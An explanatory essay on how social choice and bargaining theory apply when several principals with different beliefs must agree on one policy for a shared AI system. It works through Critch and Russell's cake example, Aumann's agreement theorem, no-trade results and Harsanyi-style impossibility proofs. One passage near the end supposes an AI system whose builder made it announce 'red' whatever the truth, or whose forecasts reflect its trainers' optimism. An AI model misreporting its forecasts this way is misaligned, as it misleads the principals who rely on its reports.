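# Negotiating over an AI policy among principals with different beliefs: what social choice theory can and cannot deliver

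## What is being negotiated, and what does it mean to differ in belief?

When an AI system acts for several parties, they have to agree on one set of instructions for it. The parties might be a couple with a household robot, a group of companies with a joint security service, or two states considering building one very powerful system together instead of one each. They will want different things from the system. Often they will also disagree about which dangers are real, how fast a technology will improve, and what the system will find once it starts work. Social choice theory, bargaining theory and voting theory offer ways to turn what individuals want into a group decision, but some of their best-known results hold only when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

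*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) models the negotiation as a choice of policy by several *principals*, the parties on whose behalf the system acts. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action after every possible history of observations and actions. The principals choose the policy before the system starts, and the system then alternates between observing and acting for a fixed number of steps. Because the policy can use the whole history, it can be *contingent*, favouring one principal if the system observes one thing and another principal if it observes something else.

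Choosing a policy in this sense is more like drafting a very long contract than hiring a manager. The principals do not decide the hard cases later, because the policy already covers them. Real owners keep some control over their machines, but Critch and Russell leave that complication to later work.

### Two inputs to a preference

Suppose two towns would each pay up to 10 units for a flood barrier. The first thinks a flood has a 10% chance and would lose 100 units in one. The second thinks a flood has a 50% chance and would lose only 20. Because their reasons differ, the same evidence can affect them differently. If a hydrologist convinces both towns that the true chance is 10%, the first will still pay up to 10 units, but the second will now pay only up to 2.

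Decision theory keeps the two reasons apart. In the standard account, which *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* sets out, subjective probability stands for what a person believes and utility for what the person desires. A principal's *belief*, or *prior*, is the set of probabilities that the principal assigns to events when the policy is chosen. A *utility function* is a set of numbers that represent how much the principal values each outcome. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats as the orthodox view of choice under uncertainty, combines them: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up, and prefer the option with the highest total. For principal *j* and policy π,

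$$\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi]=\sum_{s}\mathbb{P}^j(s;\pi)\,U^j(s),$$

where *s* runs over the possible courses of events. The superscript *j* sits on both the probability and the utility. Each principal judges the policy by that principal's own beliefs as well as by that principal's own values, and nobody has yet asked whose beliefs are right.

Some disagreements about the future are differences in value rather than belief. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies one AI agent that acts for several principals, some more patient than others, and looks for the strategy that maximizes the sum of their discounted payoffs. A patient principal and an impatient one can agree exactly on what will happen and when, but differ in how much they care about later payoffs.

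### The cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give the whole cake to Alice, give the whole cake to Bob, or cut it in half. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. But they have different beliefs about the colour. Alice thinks the cake is 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green, while Bob has these probabilities reversed. The robot will see the cake before it cuts, but Alice and Bob must fix its policy before anyone has seen it.

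Cutting the cake in half whatever its colour gives each of them 20 for certain. The policy "all to Alice if red, all to Bob if green" is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 by Alice's beliefs and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27 by Bob's. Both prefer it to the half split, although one of them is certain to end up with nothing.

Alice and Bob have made a bet with the cake as the stake. If both thought red and green equally likely, the contingent policy would be worth only 15 to each, and they would do better to share the cake, which is worth 20 to each. Alice prefers the bet only if she gives red a probability above two thirds (since 30 × ⅔ = 20), and Bob only if he gives green the same. Both are well above that threshold. In an earlier version of the example, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), Alice and Bob agree that there is a cake in the room but disagree about whether the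 robot's sensors will register a red tint or a green one. The arithmetic is the same. "Belief" here therefore covers how the system will perceive the world as well as how the world is.

The robot has three options for a red cake and three for a green one, so there are nine deterministic policies. Critch and Russell's numbers give the following values.

| If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
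|---|---|---|---|
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| half each | half each | 20 | 20 |
| half each | all to Alice | 21 | 2 |
| all to Bob | half each | 2 | 21 |
| all to Bob | all to Alice | 3 | 3 |

A policy is *ex ante Pareto-optimal* when no other policy raises one principal's expected utility without lowering another's, each judged by that principal's own beliefs before anything is observed. The top five policies in the table pass this test. The bottom four fail because the bet is better for both Alice and Bob. The even split is one of these four, which is surprising because most people would call it fair. The robot may also draw lots at the start between two policies and then follow the one drawn. Some of these mixtures pass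 too. For example, an even chance between the second and third rows passes, and is worth 28 to Alice and 22.5 to Bob.

The 27 in Alice's column and the 27 in Bob's do not mean that Alice and Bob are equally well off. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten would not change any choice Bob would make, so their scale carries no information about how Bob's pleasure compares with Alice's. Pareto-optimality requires no such comparison, which is a large part of its appeal.

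The other caution is that choices alone may not show whether people differ in belief or in value. Alice would make the same choices if she thought red and green equally likely but cared nine times as much about getting cake when the cake is red. The example rules this out by stipulating that her utility function is *state-independent*, meaning that she values an outcome the same whatever state of the world produced it. That stipulation can be wrong for real people. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, with a probability function and a utility function derived from those preferences. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record several philosophers' objection that these probabilities and utilities need not be the person's actual beliefs and desires. The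 entry still regards the view that they are the person's actual beliefs and desires as the best explanation of why such a representation fits. Even so, the objection matters to a negotiator who has to infer a party's beliefs from its demands.

### Aggregating, bargaining, voting

The table separates tasks that are easy to confuse. Striking out the bottom four rows is *aggregation*, which here means finding the policies that are Pareto-optimal given everyone's beliefs and values. A theorem of Critch and Russell describes all of these policies, for any number of principals and any length of history, but does not determine which one to pick. "All to Alice, always" is Pareto-optimal, since any change that helps Bob hurts Alice. Critch makes the same point about states: a policy that serves one player and disregards the other is Pareto-optimal, but no one would expect two nations to sign it.

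*Bargaining* means choosing one of the remaining options. Alice would prefer the second row, where she expects 29, and Bob would prefer the fourth. The bet in the middle seems like the natural compromise only because the example is symmetrical. Usually the choice will depend on what each side could get without an agreement, what counts as fair, or who can wait longer.

*Voting* starts from less information, because the principals rank the options without reporting probabilities or utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Condorcet, who found that majority rule is a plausible method with some surprising problems, and to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who asked which of all possible methods of aggregation satisfy given axioms. In the present problem, information is lost before any votes are counted. Alice would rank "all to Alice" first,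 the bet second and the half split last. She would submit the same ballot if she were only 70% sure of red, since the bet would then be worth 21 to her and the split 20. Her ballot records that she prefers the bet to the split, but not by how much, or whether she does so because of what she expects or what she wants.

### Sharing instead of racing

The step from 20 to 27 matters because the principals can walk away. Critch points out that the question of whose values a jointly owned system should serve matters only if the parties choose to own one jointly. If they cannot agree on a policy, or if the bargaining is too complicated, each may prefer a system of its own. A couple could end up with two household robots at odds with each other, and two states could end up in an arms race that leaves each side less time to make sure its own system is safe.

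The cake example shows how a difference in belief matters here. Suppose Alice and Bob each expect 22 from going their separate ways, which bargaining theory calls their *disagreement point*. They part if the only joint policy on offer is the half split, which is worth 20 to each, but they stay if somebody thinks of the contingent policy. Critch and Russell hope that shared systems able to find such policies would attract powerful parties away from competition. Critch's main motive for the work was to help prevent races between nations.

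The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch worked, gave another reason to expect differences in belief among AI developers themselves. Developers disagree widely about how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to get an advanced system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If alignment is very hard, whose values a superhuman system serves matters much less than whether it reliably serves anyone's, and a race is a bad idea for every developer in it. A developer who thinks alignment is easy has less reason to accept this. MIRI hoped for formal methods that would produce policies each party prefers both to a simple compromise and to racing.

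This is an argument about incentives, and neither paper tests it on real negotiations. States may race because they distrust each other's promises, and a better-designed policy would not remove that distrust. The cake example supports a more modest claim, that parties who ignore their differences in belief can miss an agreement they would all have preferred to acting alone.

### A disagreement that time will settle

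*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) documents a real disagreement in belief. Anthropic, the AI company, surveyed its own staff and a sample of US adults about what AI will be able to do, and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. According to a Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults answered in August 2026, and the two groups held similar views of what AI can do already. They also reasoned alike about one of the consequences. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups differ mainly over how capable AI will become and how much time it will save.

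These percentages are shares of people who gave a certain answer, not probabilities that any one person holds, so they are not like Alice's 90% and Bob's 10%. The adults could also answer "don't know", and the analysis left out those who did (between 12% and 21%, depending on the question), whereas the staff could only skip a question. Opinion also changes. When the pollster repeated the survey with other adults in September, the 39% had become 44%. An employee of an AI company may also hope for the discovery as well as expect it, and a survey answer does not separate the two. Even allowing for all this, the gap between the staff and the adults is wide.

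Such a gap could enter a negotiation between an AI laboratory and a public health service that share a system and have to divide its computing time. The laboratory wants most of the time for open-ended research and is confident that a great discovery is close. The health service wants most of it for patients and doubts the discovery. They could agree on a permanent even split. Or they could agree that research gets most of the time after 2030 if an independent panel has by then certified a Nobel-level discovery by AI, and that patients get most of it otherwise. Both sides might well be glad to sign the contingent version because, like Alice and Bob, each expects the condition to turn out in its favor. But they would have to agree on the panel in advance, because deciding whether a discovery is "Nobel-level" takes judgment, unlike the robot's observation that a cake is red.

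Critch and Russell also assume that the two sides would still disagree after a long conversation. In their model the principals have *common knowledge* of one another's beliefs, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Alice knows that Bob is 90% sure of green, Bob knows that she knows it, and neither wants to change their mind. Anthropic's staff and the American public have never shared their beliefs with each other in that way.

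## Would talking, or deferring to the AI's own forecasts, remove the disagreement?

Alice thinks the cake is probably red and Bob thinks it is probably green. They could talk before betting the cake on its colour. If each has seen something the other has not, Bob's confidence in green is evidence for green, so Alice should be less sure of red once she hears of it.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, considered two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. The probability that a person holds after taking in evidence is a *posterior*. Aumann proved that if their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, the two posteriors must be equal. (The "prior" here comes before all private evidence, so Alice's 90% and Bob's 10%, which are priors in Critch and Russell's model, are posteriors in Aumann's.)

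The proof is short and appears in Bonanno and Nehring's (1997) survey *Agreeing to Disagree*. In every situation that is still possible given what Alice and Bob commonly know, Alice's evidence must leave her at 90%, since otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. The average over all these situations is therefore also 90%. The same reasoning gives 10% for Bob. But both averages use the same prior and cover the same situations, so they must be equal, which is impossible if one is 90% and the other is 10%.

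### An exchange of estimates

The theorem does not explain how two people would get to common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring illustrate the process with two scientists, here called Carol and David, and Pacuit (2011) works through the same numbers in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence Lecture 7*. Carol and David agree that exactly one of seven laws of nature is true, and they agree on how likely each one is (the weights below are in thirty-seconds). They want to know whether a certain claim holds. The laws that make it true have a total weight of 24, so both start out giving the claim a 75% probability. They then run different experiments. Both know what each experiment would show under each law, but each sees only their own result.

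| Law | Weight | The claim is | Carol would see | David would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | false | A | X |
| 2 | 4 | true | A | X |
| 3 | 8 | true | A | Y |
| 4 | 4 | false | B | Y |
| 5 | 5 | true | C | X |
| 6 | 7 | true | C | Y |
| 7 | 2 | false | C | Y |

Suppose law 7 is true. Carol sees C, which leaves laws 5, 6 and 7, so she gives the claim a probability of 12/14, or 86%. David sees Y, which leaves laws 3, 4, 6 and 7, so he gives it 15/21, or 71%. They email each other only these two numbers. If David had seen X, he would have written 82%, so Carol rules out law 5 and moves to 7/9, or 78%. If Carol had seen B, she would have written 0%, so David rules out law 4 and moves to 15/17, or 88%. They then exchange their new numbers. If law 3 were true, Carol would now be certain of the claim. She has written 78%, so David rules out law 3 and also moves to 78%.

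David treats Carol's number as a clue to what she saw, not as an offer to bargain over, so his own number rises past hers before coming back down to meet it. Averaging the two numbers would be a different procedure, with problems of its own. The scientists can also agree and still be wrong. The claim is false under law 7, and as Bonanno and Nehring point out, the scientists end up further from the truth than the 75% they started with.

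*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that such an exchange always ends in agreement when each side's evidence can take only finitely many forms. But the probability they agree on may differ from the one they would reach by sharing the evidence itself. A LessWrong review of the paper gives a simple case. Two people each roll a fair die in private and state the probability that the numbers match. Each says one in six whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing, even if both rolled a six. The paper shows that such cases are rare because they depend on exact ties. If the dice are slightly uneven, a person's stated probability reveals their roll.

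If Alice and Bob successfully exchanged estimates, they would no longer want to bet. Suppose both began at even odds on the colour, and each then found an independent clue. Alice's clue is nine times as likely if the colour is red as if it is green, and Bob's is nine times as likely if it is green. When they compare estimates, the clues cancel out, both return to 50%, and they would rather cut the cake in half.

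### When an offer to bet is bad news

Negotiators rarely announce probabilities, but their offers also carry information. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) studied risk-averse traders who receive private information after making every exchange worth making, so that their holdings are already ex ante Pareto-optimal. They proved that everyone must be indifferent to a further trade if it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone is willing to make it. If the traders are strictly risk-averse, they do not trade at all. They have nothing left to insure against, so they would trade only in the hope of winning a bet, and the other side's willingness to trade suggests that this hope is misplaced.

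In their numerical example, a bull wins a dollar from a bear if a price rises and pays a dollar if it falls. A signal numbered 1 to 5 bears on the price. The bull cannot tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and the bear cannot tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. The signal is 3, and from their own information alone, each thinks the chance of winning is two thirds. But at signal 1 the bear would know that a rise is 80% likely and would refuse the bet. A bull who has seen "1 or 2" and finds the bear willing should therefore conclude that the signal is 2, where a rise is only 25% likely, and refuse as well. By symmetric reasoning, a bear who has seen "4 or 5" should refuse. So if the bull has seen "3 or 4" and the bear accepts, the signal must be 3, where a rise and a fall are equally likely. Neither then expects to gain from the bet, and even slight risk aversion is enough to make them refuse it.

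The theorem does not rule out the bet on the cake, however. It requires the traders to have *concordant* beliefs, which means roughly that they agree on how to interpret new information. They can still have different priors about the thing they are betting on, such as a harvest, as long as they have already traded on that difference. Alice and Bob have yet to make that trade, which is the bet itself, so the half split is not ex ante Pareto-optimal by their present beliefs.

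The theorem applies once they have signed. If Bob then sees the baker's order book and proposes new terms, Alice should consider what he might have seen there. The theorem would also apply if they had started with a common prior and a half split, because the half split would then have been Pareto-optimal and only private information could have made them want to bet.

### Where the premises give way

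Whether Alice should give up the bet therefore depends largely on whether she and Bob share a prior. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accept that utilities are personal but not that probabilities are, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each decision maker. He adds that people with common priors could never publicly disagree, yet apparently rational people do so all the time. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* takes the opposite side. One argument for common priors is that a rational belief should not depend on arbitrary features of the person who holds it. For example, if Alice would have had Bob's prior had she grown up in his house, it is hard to see why she should bet a cake on hers.

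Neither side has a proof that settles whether people's priors ought to be the same. For a negotiator, it may matter more that priors can differ in practice. Without a common prior, some patterns of belief remain impossible, as *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* sets out to show, but talking is no longer guaranteed to end in agreement.

Common knowledge is also harder to achieve than it sounds. Aaronson's *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* illustrates this with a puzzle about a hundred children with muddy foreheads, each of whom can see the other ninety-nine but not their own. A teacher asks those who know they are muddy to stand, and nobody does, however often the teacher asks. The teacher then announces that at least one forehead is muddy. Every child already knew that, but now it is common knowledge, and at the hundredth request after the announcement they all stand.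 Two delegations that have read each other's position papers are like the children before the announcement. Each knows what the other believes, but may not know whether the other is aware that it knows.

The theorem also depends on strong assumptions about how people reason. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that both update on it by the standard rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman relaxes each assumption in turn and constructs cases in which people with the same prior openly disagree. This weakens Morris's argument from experience, since public disagreement may come from a failure of one of these assumptions instead of from different priors. In a passage that Lederman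 quotes, Aaronson concludes that the difficulty of the computation is "not a major barrier to agreement". But according to the LessWrong reviewer, a person who tries it usually hears that the other side is now at 70%, tries to work out what they must have seen, and gets nowhere. At that point people do better to show each other their evidence.

The last premise is honesty. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, whom Econlib quotes, call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Misreporting that opinion can do as much harm as reporting it honestly does good. If Carol had written 0% in her first email, David would have wrongly become certain of law 4. Principals bargaining over a policy have reasons to distort their reports, and that problem needs separate treatment.

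### Persistent disagreement, and information for sale

Critch avoids these difficulties by assuming that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and still disagree. A footnote relaxes this slightly, requiring only that they have reached a "persistent disagreement" that the machine cannot mediate. Given Aumann's theorem, the assumption implies that either Alice and Bob have different priors in Aumann's sense or one of Lederman's hidden premises fails for them.

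The principals cannot tell from the record of their talks whether they have reached that point. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, prove that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the opening of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior, provided that neither claims certainty and is then contradicted. Two such people can repeat the same opposed opinions for any finite number of rounds and then suddenly agree. So a negotiator who concludes after ten meetings that the disagreement is permanent is making a judgment about the people involved, and an eleventh meeting could prove it wrong.

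Principals will often know that they have not shared all their information. For example, one state may have run secret tests of a dangerous system. Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower *Pareto weight*, the number that multiplies her expected utility in the sum the system maximises, in return for Bob's information. She would have less influence over the policy but a better idea of which policy she wants. Critch and Russell leave the design of such exchanges to future work, and it looks difficult. Alice has to agree on how much weight to give up before she knows what Bob will reveal, and she can already infer something about it from his eagerness to accept the deal. Critch proposes that each principal could state their posterior as a function of the other's, and that a procedure could then look for a pair of posteriors consistent with both functions. Critch notes that there may be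 many such pairs. If each principal would adopt whatever the other believes, any posterior they share qualifies.

### Asking the system

The principals will soon own an AI system that may know more than either of them, so they might ask it what colour the cake is and adopt its answer. In the more modest of two versions of this idea, the system acts as a mediator. It takes in both sides' evidence, draws the inferences that people find hard, and reports the beliefs that two honest and careful reasoners would reach. This could resolve many disagreements that are not persistent in Critch's sense. However, the principals would have to trust the system with their secrets, and it could not remove a difference in priors.

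A more ambitious proposal is for the principals to defer to the system's own forecast. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) define an expert as someone whose opinion would not change if everyone pooled their information. A principal who shares a prior with such an expert should adopt the expert's view. A system that has not seen the secret test results is not an expert in this sense, however much else it has read.

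Even if Alice and Bob trust the robot's forecast completely, they still disagree until they hear it. Suppose both know that the robot will announce either "95% red" or "5% red", and both will believe whatever it announces. Alice is now 90% sure of red. For her beliefs to be consistent, the forecasts she expects must average 90%, so she must think there is a 94% chance that the robot will announce "95% red". Bob, who is 90% sure against red, must think there is a 94% chance that it will announce "5% red". A policy that gives Alice the whole cake after "95% red" and Bob the whole cake after "5% red" is worth about 28.3 to each of them, more than the 27 they expect from betting on the colour. If they want the forecast to replace the bet, they have to hear it before they negotiate.

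Distrust has a stronger effect. Suppose Alice thinks the robot names the right colour 95% of the time, while Bob suspects that its builder made it say "red" no matter what. When it says "red", Alice's probability that the cake is red rises from 90% to 99.4%. Bob's stays at 10%, because on his view the robot would have said the same about a green cake. The forecast has widened the gap between them, and asking again will not help. Their beliefs are no longer concordant in Milgrom and Stokey's sense. When people are unsure how a source of information relates to the truth, they may never agree, even if they all see the same unlimited data from it.

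Bob's suspicion may be reasonable. A system's forecasts depend on choices its builder made in training, and the builder may be one of the principals. If the AI laboratory that shares computing time with the health service has a model that forecasts a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, the health service may wonder whether the forecast reflects the optimism of the people who trained the model. The forecast also affects how much computing time the laboratory gets. The health service could accept that the model is honest and very capable and still not want it to settle this question.

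The usual way to address distrust of a forecaster is to build a track record, which the principals can do for some questions. On average, it takes about 80 settled questions to get 20-to-1 evidence that a forecaster's "90%" predictions come true nine times in ten rather than eight. Forecasts of rainfall or component failures can supply that many within months. But whether there will be a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is a single question, and it will be settled only after the policy is running. A good record on rainfall is only weak evidence that a forecaster will be right about such a discovery.

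Some of the most important questions will never be answered, because the chosen policy rules out the events that would answer them. If two states build one system together, nobody will find out how a race between them would have ended. Similarly, if the health service wins the argument and research gets almost no computing time, the model's forecast that research would have led to a great discovery can't be tested.

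## Why does adding up utilities fail once beliefs differ?

The simplest rule for a robot with two owners is to add up their utilities and choose whatever gives the largest total. There is a strong argument for this rule if the owners agree about the probabilities. If they disagree, as Alice and Bob do about the cake, the same argument leads to a contradiction unless the robot ignores one of them.

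### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered lotteries whose odds everyone accepts. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the premises. Each person ranks the lotteries by expected utility, and so does the group, with a utility function of its own. The group also obeys the *Pareto principle*: if everyone thinks one lottery at least as good as another, the group must agree, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the group must strictly prefer it. Harsanyi proved that such a group maximises a weighted sum of the individual utilities,

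$$U_0 = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n + c,$$

where every weight is positive and *c* is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

Suppose Alice and Bob both think red and green are equally likely, so that every policy for the cake is a lottery with agreed odds. We can plot each outcome as a point, with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. "All to Alice" is at (30, 0), "all to Bob" at (0, 30) and the half split at (20, 20). A lottery's point is the average of its outcomes' points, weighted by the odds, so the possible lotteries fill the triangle with these three corners.

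Now let the group's utility be a height above each point. Each point has only one height, because if two lotteries share a point, Alice and Bob are both indifferent between them, so the group must be too. Because the group maximises expected utility, the height above the midpoint of any line segment is the average of the heights above its ends. The heights therefore form a flat surface, which means the group's utility is a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities plus a constant.

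The Pareto principle also makes the sheet slope upwards. Alice and Bob each value a coin toss for the whole cake at 15. A lottery with a 75% chance of halving the cake and a 25% chance of giving it all to Alice is worth 22.5 to Alice and 15 to Bob. Bob is indifferent between the two lotteries and Alice prefers the second, so the Pareto principle ranks the second higher, which requires her weight to be positive.

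The theorem excludes some rules that look reasonable. Suppose the group scored lotteries by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's. Giving the whole cake to either of them would score 0, but the coin toss would score 15 × 15 = 225. An expected utility maximiser can't value a toss above both of its possible results, so the theorem rules this scoring out. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, recalls Peter Diamond's 1967 objection that Harsanyi's rule leaves no room for fairness in the chances people get. With equal weights, the group values both the toss and giving Alice the cake at 30. Anyone who thinks the toss is better because it is fairer has to reject the premise that the group maximises expected utility.

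With the shared 50-50 belief and equal weights, the colour bet totals 15 + 15 = 30 and the half split totals 20 + 20 = 40, so the robot should cut the cake in half. The half split beats the bet under any other positive weights too, since both owners prefer it.

### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's premises do not determine the weights. If the two weights add up to one, the half split is the best policy when Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds. If her weight is above two thirds, the robot should give her the whole cake.

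Even "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of each person's utilities. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten makes his weight of one count for ten times as much, and we cannot tell from his choices which scale is right.

People also disagree about what these numbers measure. Alice values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, which means that she would swap half a cake for a two-thirds chance of a whole one. Suppose that half a cake does her exactly half as much good as a whole one, that she values it at 20 only because she dislikes risk, and that the same is true of Bob. Splitting the cake then does as much good in total as giving it all to one of them (15 + 15 = 30), but the sum of their utilities is higher if they split it (40 rather than 30).

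The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report Sen's verdict that the theorem is "primarily a representation theorem", a mathematical achievement and not a defence of utilitarianism. Weymark, who had helped to formalise the objection, traces it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) to the claim that expected utility theory is ordinal. On this view, utilities represent how a person ranks lotteries, but a utilitarian needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. Greaves replies that words such as "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to adopt that scale, and that the dispute is about the meaning of a word.

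Principals who negotiate over a robot can mostly ignore this dispute. They want a policy that respects their preferences, and these utilities represent preferences whatever else they measure. The dispute matters if Bob complains that the weights are unfair to him, because he must then say what he is getting less of.

### A ranking that fits no belief

In the original case, Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green. We can plot each policy at the expected utilities that Alice and Bob calculate from their own beliefs. The robot can still draw lots between policies, so every line between two points is still available and the flat-sheet argument still works. Mongin proves this step in general in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. The Pareto principle therefore still requires the group to maximise a weighted sum of expected utilities, each calculated with that principal's own probabilities.

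With equal weights, the bet scores 27 + 27 = 54 and the half split scores 40, so the group takes the bet, as both Alice and Bob want. But no belief about the colour would explain the group's other preferences. Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and splits it in half if it is green. The total is then 47 (29 for Alice and 18 for Bob), which is higher than the 40 from always splitting it. If the robot instead gives her the whole cake only when it is green, the total is 23, which is lower than 40. So when the cake is red, the group prefers giving it all to Alice over splitting it, and when it is green, the group prefers splitting it, although neither Alice nor Bob cares what colour the cake is.

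The group's apparent opinion about the colour also changes with the stakes. Splitting the cake if the colour is red and giving it all to Bob if the colour is green scores 47, while the reverse scores 23. The group prefers a certain split to giving Bob the whole cake for certain, so it seems to think red is more likely. If we replace "all to Bob" with "all to Alice" in both policies, the scores swap and the group seems to think green is more likely.

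Suppose instead that the designer requires the robot to have one belief and one state-independent utility function. With equal weights, this robot values the half split at 40 and giving the whole cake to either owner at 30. Splitting the cake is therefore better than giving it to Alice if it is red or to Bob if it is green. So the robot rejects the bet whatever it believes about the colour, even though both owners prefer the bet.

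Giving one owner more weight does not remove the conflict. Suppose the robot adopts Alice's belief and gives her 80% of the weight. It then values "all to Alice" at 24, the half split at 20 and "all to Bob" at 6. Consider a policy that gives Bob the whole cake if it is green. If the cake is red, the policy gives it all to Alice with probability 1/4 and otherwise splits it in half. This policy is worth 20.25 to Alice and 28.5 to Bob, so both prefer it to the half split. The robot values it at 19.5, so it prefers the half split.

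### Why one weight must be zero

The proof of impossibility puts such comparisons into a table. Choose a reference outcome and set everyone's utility for it to zero. Then consider the policy that produces outcome *x* in state *s* and the reference outcome in every other state. Principal *i* values this policy at *p<sub>i</sub>*(*s*)*u<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome. Because the group must add, it values the policy at

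$$V(s,x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i(x).$$

A group with a single belief *p* and a single state-independent utility *u* would value outcome *x* in state *s* at *p*(*s*)*u*(*x*). In a table of these products, every row is a multiple of every other row. If the half split of the cake is the reference outcome, a whole cake is worth 10 and no cake is worth −20. With equal weights, the group's table is as follows.

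| | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 0 | −17 |
| Green | −17 | 0 | 7 |

Neither row is a multiple of the other. To test this for any weights, multiply the corners diagonally. If the rows were multiples of each other, the two products would be equal, but here they are 7 × 7 = 49 and (−17) × (−17) = 289, which differ by 240. With weights *w<sub>A</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* the difference is

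$$240\,w_A w_B = 0.8\times 300\times w_A w_B.$$

The 0.8 comes from the difference in beliefs (0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1) and the 300 from the difference in values (20 × 20 − 10 × 10). The first factor would be zero if Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, and the second would be zero if they had the same values or exactly opposite ones. Neither factor is zero here, so the difference can be zero only if one of the weights is zero.

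A similar argument covers larger groups. Add up the table over all the states. Probabilities sum to one, so the group's utility for each outcome must be *u*(*x*) = Σ*w<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub>*(*x*). Put this back into the requirement that *V*(*s*,*x*) = *p*(*s*)*u*(*x*), and the result is

$$\sum_i w_i\,[\,p(s)-p_i(s)\,]\,u_i(x)=0$$

for every state and outcome. Suppose that the principals' values are diverse, in the sense that no one's utility function can be built by adding up multiples of the others' and a constant. Then the terms can't cancel one another, and each must be zero by itself. So every principal who has any weight must hold exactly the group's belief. Two principals who disagree cannot both have weight.

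The proof assumes that we can attach any outcome to any state. This suits a system that can make its actions depend on whatever it observes, such as a robot that looks at the cake before cutting it. It would be a strange assumption for most public decisions, since nobody can arrange, for example, for a dam to hold only if an election goes a certain way.

### Three theorems with different premises

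Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, looked for a general procedure for making group decisions that forms the group's belief from individual beliefs alone and its values from individual values alone. If everyone held the same belief, the group had to hold it too, and the final decision had to be Pareto-optimal. They proved that the only procedures meeting these conditions copy one person's beliefs.

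Dropping the separation, so that the group's belief can depend on what people want, does not make a compromise possible between two people who differ in both belief and value. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) showed that the only expected utility rankings that respect two such people's unanimous strict preferences are their own two, whatever procedure is used to find a ranking. In a sequel, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), they found that even when utilities may depend on the state, a compromise is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

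*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) extends the result to any number of people and to Savage's version of decision theory, which uses events that can be divided as finely as one likes instead of lotteries with known odds. If the group only has to follow preferences that everyone holds strictly, the one solution is to copy one person in everything. If the group must also side with Bob whenever Alice is indifferent, as the strong Pareto principle requires, there is no solution. For example, Alice is indifferent between the colour bet and a lottery that gives her the whole cake with a 90% chance and gives it to Bob otherwise, since both are worth 27 to her. Bob values the bet at 27 and the lottery at 3. A group that copied Alice would be indifferent between them, but the strong Pareto principle requires it to prefer the bet.

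Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem applies to procedures that must handle every possible set of opinions. The later results need only one disagreement, so a designer who knows exactly what Alice and Bob think, and has to serve only them, runs into the same difficulty.

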